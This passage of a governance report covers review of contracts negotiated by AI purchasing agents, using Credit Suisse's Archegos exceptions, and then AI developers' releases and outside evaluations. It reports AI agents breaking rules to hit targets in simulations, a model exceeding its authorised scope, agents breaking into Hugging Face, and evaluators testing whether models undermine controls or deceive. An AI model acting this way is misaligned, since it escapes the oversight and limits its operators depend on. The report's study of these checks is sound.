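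Salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in the quarters when closing a deal earned them more. The mispricing cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue. The 2013 account, which describes an earlier version of the study, reports that 75% of sales took place on the last day of the quarter and that the lost revenue was about as much as the vendor paid in commissions overall.

The estimate covers only the mispricing, not the whole pay plan. Kwak notes that the plan may also make people work harder, which could more than pay for the discounts. Managers at software companies defend it as the only way to keep their best salespeople. One of Kwak's readers, who had spent 25 years in the industry, blamed management instead. In his experience, salespeople could rarely give 30% off without permission, so executives chasing a quarterly figure must have approved it. His explanation is more worrying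 for a company designing a review, because it means the approvers were working to the same deadline as the sellers.

Larkin measured prices, so it is a guess that salespeople give away liability or data terms in the same way. The guess seems reasonable because a price cut slightly reduces the seller's commission, while a weaker liability clause usually doesn't reduce it at all.

A rush of deals also leaves reviewers less time for each one. The manufacturer's reviewers receive 600 escalated deals a year, or 150 a quarter. If 75% of a quarter's deals arrived in its final week, the reviewers would have 28 hours to check about 112 deals, or 15 minutes for each instead of 45.

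### Reviewers who answer to the deal owner

A manager with his own target is a poor check on his staff. *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?* (Benson, 2013), a draft study of human sales managers at 244 firms, examined managers who were close to meeting a personal quota and so had a private reason to keep weak salespeople and lower those salespeople's quotas. Benson estimates that this interest explains 13% to 15% of such decisions. The decisions concerned staff, not contract terms, but a purchasing manager who is $20,000 short of his savings target has a similar reason to want the box deal approved.

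Judging a reviewer on turnaround time can weaken review about as much as direct pressure from the deal owner, even if the two never speak. She can meet the target by asking fewer questions, which improves the monthly figures but makes her reviews less thorough. A company that tracks her speed should also track how often she amends or refuses deals.

The *In-house solicitors thematic review* (2023) by the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, drew on 20 interviews and a questionnaire answered by more than 1,200 lawyers employed by the organisations they advise. Most respondents were confident that pressure would not affect their advice. But 10% said that trying to meet the organisation's priorities had compromised their regulatory obligations, and 5% had felt pressure to suppress or ignore information that conflicted with those obligations.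 The SRA often linked the compromised obligations to heavy and growing workloads.

These figures may be too low, because the lawyers were answering their own regulator. In Legal Futures' *SRA in-house lawyer review fails to recognise “severity of risks”*, a group of in-house lawyers argued that pressure to compromise is common and that the review had underreported it. However, Legal Futures' *Minority of in-house lawyers face ethical challenges, SRA finds* reports that most respondents did not think they faced unusual pressure compared with lawyers at law firms. It also quotes one who raised concerns with senior leaders and had to leave.

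Ordinary commercial terms may be especially hard to defend. Legal Futures' *Work starts on ethical leadership initiative for “under pressure” in-house lawyers* describes research interviews which found that lawyers needed allies in the business for a refusal to succeed. The lines that lawyers would not cross tended to involve crime, large financial consequences, or a greater risk of death, injury or serious environmental harm, all of which are far more serious than a damages cap that is $33,500 too low.

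Compliance staff face the same mixed feelings from senior executives. NAVEX's *2026 State of Risk & Compliance Report* (2026) surveyed nearly 1,200 risk and compliance leaders. Among senior executives, 88% called compliance programmes a strategic advantage and 47% called them a "necessary evil" (they could choose both). Where respondents said that senior leaders tolerated more compliance risk for revenue or new business, 23% reported legal or regulatory action against the organisation in the past two years, compared with 15% where they said leaders set a good example. This is a correlation, and people may judge their leaders more harshly after a scandal. NAVEX also has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells compliance software.

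### How Credit Suisse's exceptions became normal

Archegos Capital Management was a family office, a firm that invests one family's money. Credit Suisse let it bet on shares through swaps, contracts in which the bank pays the client if the shares rise and the client pays the bank if they fall. To protect itself, the bank takes a deposit called margin. A client with $1 billion of swaps deposits $200 million at 20% margin, but only $75 million at 7.5%. If the shares fall by 15% and the client can't pay, the larger deposit covers the $150 million loss, while the smaller one leaves the bank $75 million short.

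Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion after Archegos defaulted in March 2021. The *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the law firm Paul, Weiss prepared for a committee of the bank's directors, traces the loss to a series of exceptions.

In 2017 an automatic rule would have required Archegos to deposit more because its portfolio had become lopsided. Archegos asked the bank to waive the charge, since its bets in another account pointed the other way. The bank removed the rule for this client and had staff monitor the balance weekly. When Archegos went over the new threshold, the bank gave it time to recover, once as long as five months.

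In 2019 Archegos asked Credit Suisse for lower margin on its swaps, arguing that a competing bank required less. Credit Suisse cut the rate from an average of about 20% to 7.5%. It was reassured by its contractual rights to demand more margin and to end the swaps, but the report calls these protections "illusory" because the business seems never to have intended to use them. Margin was also a fixed sum for the life of each swap, so it shrank as a percentage of the swap's value when the shares rose.

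By spring 2020 the bets no longer offset each other and the original reason for the exceptions had gone, but the exceptions stayed in place. By September the average margin on the swaps was 5.9%.

| Date | Exposure | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Over $200 million | $20 million | The risk department asked whether the business was comfortable with the margin, and it was |
| July 2020 | $828 million in a stress test | $250 million | Staff discussed a new margin system and never introduced it |
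| September 2020 | Nearly $500 million in a milder stress test that the business had asked for | $250 million | A senior committee discussed the client and set no deadline |
| Early 2021 | Still above both limits | Raised to $50 million and $500 million | The risk department asked for $1 billion more margin, and the business refused to demand it |

The head of the business's own risk unit was one of several people who could have stopped this. He could have demanded more margin at three days' notice, but he had previously covered Archegos in a sales role. In February 2021 engineers told him that the rules on Archegos's other account would require $3 billion more. He asked for gentler rules, which required about $1.3 billion, and the investigators found no evidence that he gave the larger number to the independent risk department.

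That department could have insisted on deadlines. One of its analysts had warned that the business's risk unit lacked people willing to push back, but his superiors accepted the business's arguments. The committee that discussed Archegos in September did not discuss it again for nearly six months. Neither of the two heads of the business believed he was responsible for the American swaps. The investment bank's chief executive and the group's chief risk officer could not recall hearing of Archegos any earlier than two days before it defaulted.

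Credit Suisse paid Archegos $2.4 billion in excess collateral between 11 and 19 March, while Archegos ignored the bank's proposal for higher margin. Bloomberg reports that the bank later ousted nine executives, punished 23 people in all and recovered about $70 million in pay, roughly 1.3% of the loss.

Credit Suisse paid for this investigation, and *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess* notes that the result largely supported the bank's first response. But in their reports, British and American regulators also sharply criticized how the bank ran the business. Any warning can look obvious to investigators who know the outcome, though breaches of more than ten times a limit were hard to miss even at the time.

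The controls in this case worked as far as they could. The systems detected the danger, and the investigators found no fraud by the staff. The manufacturer could likewise detect every exclusivity clause and still end up with exclusive suppliers everywhere if reviewers used each approval to justify the next. It would also find it harder to recover than the bank, which had a right to change its terms after signing.

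### Split deals and side letters

Splitting is easiest to find by counting the agreements just below and just above the $50,000 approval threshold. Suppose that last year the manufacturer signed 90 agreements worth between $45,000 and $50,000, and 20 worth between $50,000 and $55,000. Without the threshold, the two numbers should be fairly close. Some of the gap may be harmless, for example if a buyer bargained a $51,000 quote down to $49,500 to avoid the paperwork. The next step is to add up the agreements with each supplier over a few months and see which totals would have needed approval.

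A deal owner can also avoid a limit by moving the whole deal to another company in the group. In December 2020, as part of a wider reorganisation, Credit Suisse transferred Archegos's swaps to another of its British companies, which had a higher limit for stress losses. The swaps exceeded that limit immediately. A buyer at the manufacturer could similarly avoid a limit by signing through a foreign subsidiary with a looser authority matrix, so the count should cover the whole group.

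A side letter is a promise made outside a contract that changes its terms. It may be a formal letter, an email or a remark on the phone. Many are legitimate because lawyers on both sides have reviewed them. Harmful ones are meant to keep the promise hidden from a lawyer or an accountant.

In January 2000, for example, the American database company Informix settled a case with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, over sales it had recorded too early or should not have recorded at all. Some of its staff had backdated contracts. Others had made side agreements with resellers, such as a right to a refund or a promise that Informix would find buyers for the software. A reseller that can return the software has not firmly bought it, so the contracts in the files overstated the company's income. Informix had to restate its results for 1994 to 1996, and its reported profit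 for 1996 became a loss.

A reviewer who read only those contracts would have seen a normal sale. The evidence was in refunds, unpaid invoices and the customers' own copies of the promises. Each year, a company can ask a sample of its suppliers or customers to confirm in writing that the contract contains every promise. It can also ask the deal owner to sign the same statement, which makes careless promises less likely and deliberate ones easier to punish.

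An agent's chat messages can have the effect of a side letter even when nobody at the company intends it. In the vending simulation, for example, the agent told a supplier that it bought from nobody else.

### Reviews that come too late

The pressure to accept the box deal grows over time, even though its terms stay equally bad. The manufacturer can refuse on 3 March and lose almost nothing. By 9 March, the rival supplier may have sold its capacity to someone else. In April, after the first delivery, refusing could lead to a dispute with the supplier and stop the packing line.

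At Credit Suisse, a client's terms became harder to challenge over two years. In 2019 the bank could have declined to lower the client's margin and risked losing some business, but by February 2021 it would have had to ask the client for billions. When the risk department proposed asking for $1 billion, the business side replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business".

Some review requests arrive late because the supplier set a short deadline, which is an old sales tactic. The purchasing software should record when the negotiation began, when the supplier set its deadline and when the reviewer received the file. If the buyer had the offer for three weeks and the reviewer had it for a day, the buyer caused the delay. The reviewer can also ask the supplier for five more days, which often does no harm.

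### What slow review costs

Deal owners have good reasons to complain about review. Suppose a contract would save the manufacturer $2,000 a year, and each week of waiting carries a 5% chance that the supplier withdraws the offer. A one-week wait costs $100 on average, more than the $90 cost of the review. If the reviewer finds no problems in most deals, the buyer notices only the delay.

The fear of losing a client was also reasonable at Credit Suisse, because Archegos had accounts at other banks and said that one of them charged less. But the business should have weighed that fear against the size of the possible loss. The year before, a fund called Malachite had defaulted and cost Credit Suisse $214 million, about 31 times the $6.9 million it had brought in over the whole relationship.

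Excessive review can cause the conduct it is meant to prevent. If a $51,000 order waits two weeks for a signature and a $49,000 order goes through at once, honest employees will start to split orders. If a lawyer insists on reading every email to a supplier, people will use the phone. Little good data exists on how many deals companies lose to slow review or how many employees go around the process, and both sides tend to argue from anecdotes. The manufacturer could measure its lost deals by recording why each one failed and how long it had waited for a reviewer.

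### What changes when agents negotiate

An agent earns no commission, so it has no personal reason to close a deal by 31 March. But the deal owner can give the agent his own deadline in one line of instructions, and the agent will then apply that deadline to hundreds of negotiations at once.

| Claim about agents | Measured or inferred? |
|---|---|
| They let a company negotiate many more deals | Reported by companies such as Walmart, without a measurement of the effect on review |
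| They leave reviewers less time for each deal | Inferred from the number of deals, unless the company adds reviewers or skips some reviews |
| They make delay easier to blame on the reviewer | Inferred |
| They may break rules to reach a target | Measured in simulations |
| They leave fuller records | Seen in trials, inferred for ordinary companies |
| Software can apply a limit to everyone alike | Tested in prototypes, though people can still change the limit |

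When an agent speeds up negotiation, the reviewer can be blamed for delays even though she works as fast as before. Suppose a buyer used to spend 15 working days negotiating a deal, and review took another three, or 17% of the total time. If an agent finishes the negotiation in one day and review still takes three, review accounts for 75% of the total and will look like the bottleneck.

Fuller records help the reviewer. A human buyer's concessions on the phone leave no trace, while a complete log shows when the agent offered a longer term and what instruction it was following. Software can compare concessions across thousands of deals, look for clusters below a review threshold and list every exception that a manager has renewed. In *How Salespeople Game the System*, Gardner, Wong and Butler (2025) recommend data analytics for catching salespeople who abuse incentive plans, for example by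 inventing customers or holding deals back for a better month. The same checks should be easier to run on an agent's logs. They only help if someone outside the deal owner's department runs them and the logs cover every channel the agent uses.

Software also applies a limit however important the client is, but people can remove the limit, as Credit Suisse did with an automatic margin rule when a client objected. An enforced limit shifts the pressure from the individual deal to whoever can edit the limit, so a request in the last week of March to raise the agent's price ceiling deserves at least as much suspicion as a bad contract. NAVEX expects AI to strengthen decisions in well-run organisations and to spread existing gaps in others. This is an opinion, not a survey result, but it fits Credit Suisse's experience.

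### Service times, budgets and bonuses

The manufacturer can answer the complaint about delay by promising a review time for each class of risk:

| Deal | Who reviews it | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder on the unchanged template | Software, plus a random sample for a person | None |
| One departure with a fallback in the playbook | One reviewer | One working day |
| New wording on liability or indemnity | Legal reviewer | Three working days |
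| Exclusivity, a new supplier or a new use of data | Legal and compliance reviewers | Five working days |

The time limit for review should start when the file is complete, so that any delay from a missing quote counts against the deal owner. If the time runs out, the deal should go to another reviewer or to the head of legal, and should never count as approved. A deal owner who needs an answer sooner can ask the head of purchasing to sign a request for a fast review, and the company should count each owner's requests.

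These promises are realistic only if deals arrive evenly. Twelve escalated deals a week take the two reviewers about nine hours, which they can manage easily. In a quarter-end rush, they would break every promise in the table, so the purchasing department should spread its bonus dates as well as its renewal dates over the year.

Reviewers also need a budget that the deal owner doesn't control. If purchasing pays for each review, it can save money by requesting fewer. The legal department's budget should instead rise with the number of deals. If the agent goes from 4,000 agreements a year to 8,000 and still escalates 15%, the basic reviews will take 900 hours instead of 450. The company should find those hours before it expands the agent's work. Companies often add work without adding resources, which was the most common internal challenge in NAVEX's survey, at 41%. According to Norton Rose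 Fulbright, the SRA's suggestions for legal teams include formal terms on how colleagues instruct them and software that tracks their capacity. A reviewer can then cite the terms or the capacity data when a buyer wants an answer by five o'clock. Reporting to someone outside purchasing would protect her further.

Reducing the pressure at its source may be cheaper still. A flat commission rate would remove most of the reward for moving a deal into a particular quarter. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011) describes a large company whose sales rose by $1 million a month after it removed quotas. That is only one company, though, and Kwak suspects that experienced salespeople would treat any new plan as a pay cut. Purchasing bonuses are probably easier to change. The manufacturer could pay the packaging buyer half of his bonus at signing and the rest a year later, minus the cost of late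 deliveries and disputes. This would give him a financial reason to care about the damages cap.

Exceptions need an end date and a stated reason. If the head of purchasing accepts a lower damages cap because a supplier has never delivered late, the approval should lapse after twelve months or at the first late delivery, whichever comes sooner. Software can then restore the standard limit for the next contract, and anyone who wants the exception again has to make a new case for it.

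## How AI developers review their own contracts and releases

The companies that build AI agents face the same kind of pressure as the manufacturer's packaging buyer, with far more money at stake. Their contracts set who may use a model and for what, and their release decisions set when the company starts earning money from it. Several of these decisions have become public through the companies' own publications, lawsuits, or former employees.

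### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The US Department of Defense began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. In July 2025 the two signed a $200 million contract, according to UA.News' *Anthropic asks US appeals court to reconsider case over Pentagon decision*. That September the department insisted on access to Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

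On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive explained the company's limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that a promise to obey the law would not prevent mass surveillance, because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. He also argued that current models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets with no person involved. He said the department had threatened to drop Anthropic, label it a "supply chain risk", and use emergency production powers to force it to remove the limits.

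The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. The two sides therefore claimed to agree on what the military should not do, but disagreed about whether a supplier could write those limits into the contract.

The government's best argument is that a commander who depends on a model needs to know it won't refuse a lawful order during an operation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations, and an appeals court later accepted this. Amodei agreed that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions.

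On 27 February, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the last draft, received overnight, made almost no progress and included "legalese" that would let the department disregard the safeguards "at will". Anthropic refused it. The administration blacklisted the company the same day, and formal notices under two laws followed on 4 March.

Refusing cost Anthropic far more than the $200 million contract was worth. The company says it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That is its own figure in a lawsuit, but even a tenth of it could exceed the contract's value. A reviewer who compared only the contract's value with the risk of its terms would have badly underestimated the cost of refusing.

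The courts have split on the government's response. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block work the Pentagon considered authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges' view that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports her view that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest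 and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

Henderson's point fits ordinary contract practice, in which a customer who dislikes a disclosed limit can buy from someone else. The government went well beyond that. But the majority worried, as any buyer of an AI agent could, about limits inside the model. Unlike a limit written in a contract, the supplier can change these without the customer's agreement, and the customer may find out only when the model refuses.

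Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

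### OpenAI signs first and amends later

OpenAI signed an agreement with the Department of War on 27 February, hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic. OpenAI published part of the text the next day and, after heavy criticism, announced additional wording on 2 March. The table uses the clauses in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

| Subject | Published on 28 February | Announced on 2 March |
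|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes", subject to the limits below | No change |
| Surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, in line with listed laws | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought |
| Intelligence agencies | No exclusion | The department affirmed that agencies such as the NSA will not use the service without a new agreement |
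| Autonomous weapons | The system may not independently direct them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | No change |

The first surveillance clause had two gaps that a contract reviewer would look for. It banned only "unconstrained" monitoring, which suggests that monitoring under some constraint was acceptable. It also left out purchased data, the example Amodei had given in public two days earlier. The new wording covers purchased data, but the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room to argue about incidental surveillance. Neither of the new clauses that OpenAI quoted includes the assurance about the NSA.

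The weapons clause depends on the customer's own rules, so it adds no limit where department policy doesn't require human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen it. But in the published clause, only the directive on testing autonomous systems is dated.

OpenAI relies more on technical control. It runs the models in its own cloud with its own safety software, keeps security-cleared staff involved, and says that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. These controls resemble the enforced limits recommended for the manufacturer's agent, and they probably offer more protection than the contract's wording, provided the models can't control a weapon over a network. OpenAI can also terminate the contract if the department breaks it.

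OpenAI said it signed because the military needs strong AI and because a deal might calm the dispute between the government and the AI companies. It asked the department to offer every developer the same terms and opposed the designation of Anthropic. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the original announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*. TechRadar reported that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the first wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered".

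On 3 March, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the deal, that the parties had agreed on the new language but not signed it. OpenAI was lucky to get it, because a customer that already has a signed contract usually has little reason to reopen it. This customer had some reason to, since it had just cut off Anthropic and was facing criticism of its own. The box supplier would have no such reason to reopen a signed contract.

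Both developers could refuse these terms, but only Anthropic did. Outsiders can check Anthropic's position against the court record and OpenAI's against the clauses it chose to publish. They can't see how the military uses either company's models on classified networks, so they can't tell whether anyone is keeping to the limits.

### Three decisions about releases

A joint safety board of OpenAI and Microsoft was supposed to approve OpenAI's models before they reached the public through Microsoft's products. In June 2024 The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without that approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. Outsiders learned of the test more than a year after it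 happened, because Kokotajlo spoke to a reporter. If software had enforced the approval requirement, the test would not have gone ahead until the board had decided.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a public set of safety rules first issued in 2023, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. Semafor and Transformer reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. It promised safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models instead.

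The argument has some merit, since a pause by one company doesn't stop the others. But it resembles Archegos's argument to Credit Suisse that a competing bank asked for less, and any developer could use it to justify loosening almost any limit. The people bound by the rule could also rewrite it, and they did so when keeping it threatened to become expensive. Two days later, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms at great cost, so neither decision alone reliably shows how the company treats its limits. Because the policy is public, outsiders can at least compare the old text with the new.

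Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI was shelving the October public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. A purchasing agent with the same fault might grant a supplier exclusivity without approval because it seemed useful.

This is the best example here of a developer putting a test result ahead of a launch date. But OpenAI's commercial interests may have favoured the same choice. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and another such incident could have cost more than a late release. A harder test would be a model that is slightly unsafe, very profitable and unlikely to make the news. Outsiders can see that OpenAI called off the October release, but they have to trust its account of the tests behind that decision.

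### Outside evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access Anthropic's employees have, and Altman promised to match it. Outside testers had usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. These tests also reveal little about a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors models everywhere it uses them. A contract reviewer who sees only the signed document has the same difficulty.

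Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consultancy that already ran a joint business group with it. Anthropic pays for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points to an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such arrangements, because an evaluator with other significant business at a developer could lose that business. Accenture's position is much like that of a reviewer who gets their performance appraisal from the deal owner, though it may still do excellent work.

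METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, is a more independent choice. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that the team has only six people. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and to leave some of the company's work unreviewed, a problem the manufacturer's two reviewers also have.

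OpenAI's programme began badly when the company dismissed three employees in October. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC story, quotes one of the three, Mikita Balesni, as saying that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals, but if employees are afraid to speak, evaluators will learn less from interviews.

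On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) collects the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce gives the length of its own pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their controls, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
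| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site; findings for OpenAI and the public |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. It can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

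In return, Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal affects its conclusions. This right is a stronger version of the "not checked" line in the manufacturer's decision record, and it may be the most useful term in the agreement.

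In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of what Altman promised. That conclusion seems right, because assessors have to ask to speak to other employees, while few employees need permission to talk to their colleagues.

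The announced terms at both companies let evaluators examine and publish, but not stop a release. If the evaluators find a serious fault, the executives who want the release will decide what to do about it, though they may have to explain their decision publicly.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the developer xAI) signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the accord's four layers: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

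The committee is the layer most likely to overrule a chief executive, so its exact powers matter. Crowell & Moring says it oversees the work and receives reports. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says it also enforces the repairs. A committee that only receives reports could learn of a dangerous model and have no established way to stop it. The committee's members may be independent of management, but they are still directors of a company that wants to sell the model.

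The accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps a stricter law later. The argument for starting with a voluntary accord is that six competitors agreed to it at once, while Congress was still considering a bill with similar requirements.

Since then, the companies have mostly set deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies would form the internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by the same day. The auditors could start work a month before the companies have settled the minimum standards. Folha de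 Pernambuco's *EUA* reported that the companies also stressed the need for standards for the audits themselves.

Investigators with legal powers may learn more than the auditors. Baker Botts expects the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition regulator, to compel executives to testify and hand over documents in its investigation of several AI companies. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that it put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegation is unproven, but a lawsuit can uncover internal messages that a company would not voluntarily show an evaluator.

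These checks cover how models behave and how developers control them, but none gives an outsider a say in the contracts developers sign with customers. If OpenAI negotiates another agreement with the Defense Department, its lawyers and executives will again be the only people on its side who can catch a bad clause before it signs.

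## Assigning responsibility, keeping records and testing the review

The outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic can report a dangerous model, but they cannot stop its release. The manufacturer can give stronger powers to the people who check its purchasing agent. It should decide who holds each power before a deal goes wrong, because afterward some of the people involved will have a reason to keep the agent running.

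### Roles and their powers

| Role | Power | Who holds it at the manufacturer | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent owner | Decides what the agent may be used for, and answers for its deals | Head of purchasing | Chief executive |
| Reviewer | Amends or refuses a deal | Legal and compliance reviewers | Head of legal |
| Stop holder | Halts the agent and withdraws its open offers without asking anyone | Systems manager on duty | Head of IT |
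| Internal auditor | Reads every log and tests the reviewers | An outside accountant, a few days each quarter | Board |
| Board | Sees the exceptions and can end them | Directors | Shareholders |

The owner should be a named person. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, would let a company tie an agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A department is a poor choice, because its members can each assume a colleague is responsible, as the two heads of the Credit Suisse business did. If the owner changes jobs, the agent should stop until someone else accepts responsibility for it in writing. A register of agents and their owners makes it easy to find agents without an owner. Singapore's government technology agency is building one for the public sector, according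 to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

The software has to block any deal the reviewer refuses, and the purchasing department must have no say in her pay or appraisal. The head of purchasing can overrule her on commercial risks but not on legal ones, and must put each decision to overrule her in writing and send the board a copy.

Stopping the agent should be easier than restarting it. The owner and both reviewers should be able to stop it, as well as the stop holder, so that someone is always available to do so. Restarting it should require the agreement of both the head of purchasing and the head of legal.

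The board can read a one-page quarterly summary instead of the contracts themselves. The summary should list the refusals that managers overruled, the exceptions they renewed, the limits they raised and the times someone stopped the agent. Credit Suisse's directors could have learned about Archegos from a page like this long before it defaulted.

IMDA's example divides these duties among senior decision makers, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users. It does not include a legal reviewer who can refuse a contract, so a company that used it for a purchasing agent would have to add one.

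A company with thirty employees can't fill five separate roles. The owner can also be the stop holder but must not be the reviewer, and nobody should audit their own decisions.

### Who may change the mandate

Under the mandate quoted earlier, purchasing and legal must both agree to any change. But either department should be able to tighten a limit alone, because a tighter limit can at worst make the company lose a deal.

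| Change | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Lower a limit or remove a permitted term | Head of purchasing or head of legal |
| Raise a limit on price, quantity or duration | Both |
| Let the agent agree a new type of term | Both, and the compliance reviewer |
| Replace the model or reword the agent's instructions | Both, after a new test |

The packaging buyer can propose any of these changes but cannot approve them. IMDA says a person should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Under that rule, a buyer who may sign for $50,000 cannot authorise an agent to sign for $80,000.

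IMDA also suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as prompt refinements, and a full review for a new model. A lighter review of prompt changes is risky for an agent that negotiates, because a one-line deadline such as "try to close every deal by 31 March" could pass as a refinement. For a purchasing agent, only corrections that don't change the prompt's meaning should count as minor.

Authority can also expire by default. In one of IMDA's case studies, the data-privacy company Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director signs a new authorisation that limits which employee records the agent may use and how much it may pay out, so the previous month's authority can't carry over by accident.

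### A central committee or reviewers in each division

If the manufacturer's spare-parts division starts using its own agent, the company could send every escalated deal to a central committee or let each division review its own deals.

A committee can apply one standard across divisions and see totals that no single division sees. If the packaging and spare parts divisions each commit to paying the same supplier $300,000 a year, neither commitment needs the chief financial officer's approval, but the $600,000 total does. Committee members also don't depend on the deal owner for their performance appraisals.

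A committee would be slow. If it met monthly, it would have to review 50 of the manufacturer's 600 escalated deals at each meeting, which would take more than eight hours at ten minutes each. The average deal would wait about two weeks. At the 5% weekly risk of losing the offer assumed earlier, that delay would cost about $200 on a contract that saves $2,000 a year, more than twice the cost of the review. A committee can also discuss a problem without anyone acting on it, as Credit Suisse's committee did with Archegos.

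Reviewers inside a division answer faster and know how a late delivery affects the packing line. But they work beside the people whose deals they review, which may make it harder to refuse them. Two divisions may also give the same supplier different answers, and the supplier will go to the more lenient one next time.

It seems best for the committee to approve mandates, playbook changes and exceptions, and for individual reviewers to decide on deals. The reviewers can work in the divisions if the head of legal hires and appraises them. This is a judgement based on how each arrangement tends to fail, because nobody appears to have compared them on deals that agents negotiated.

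### Singapore's framework

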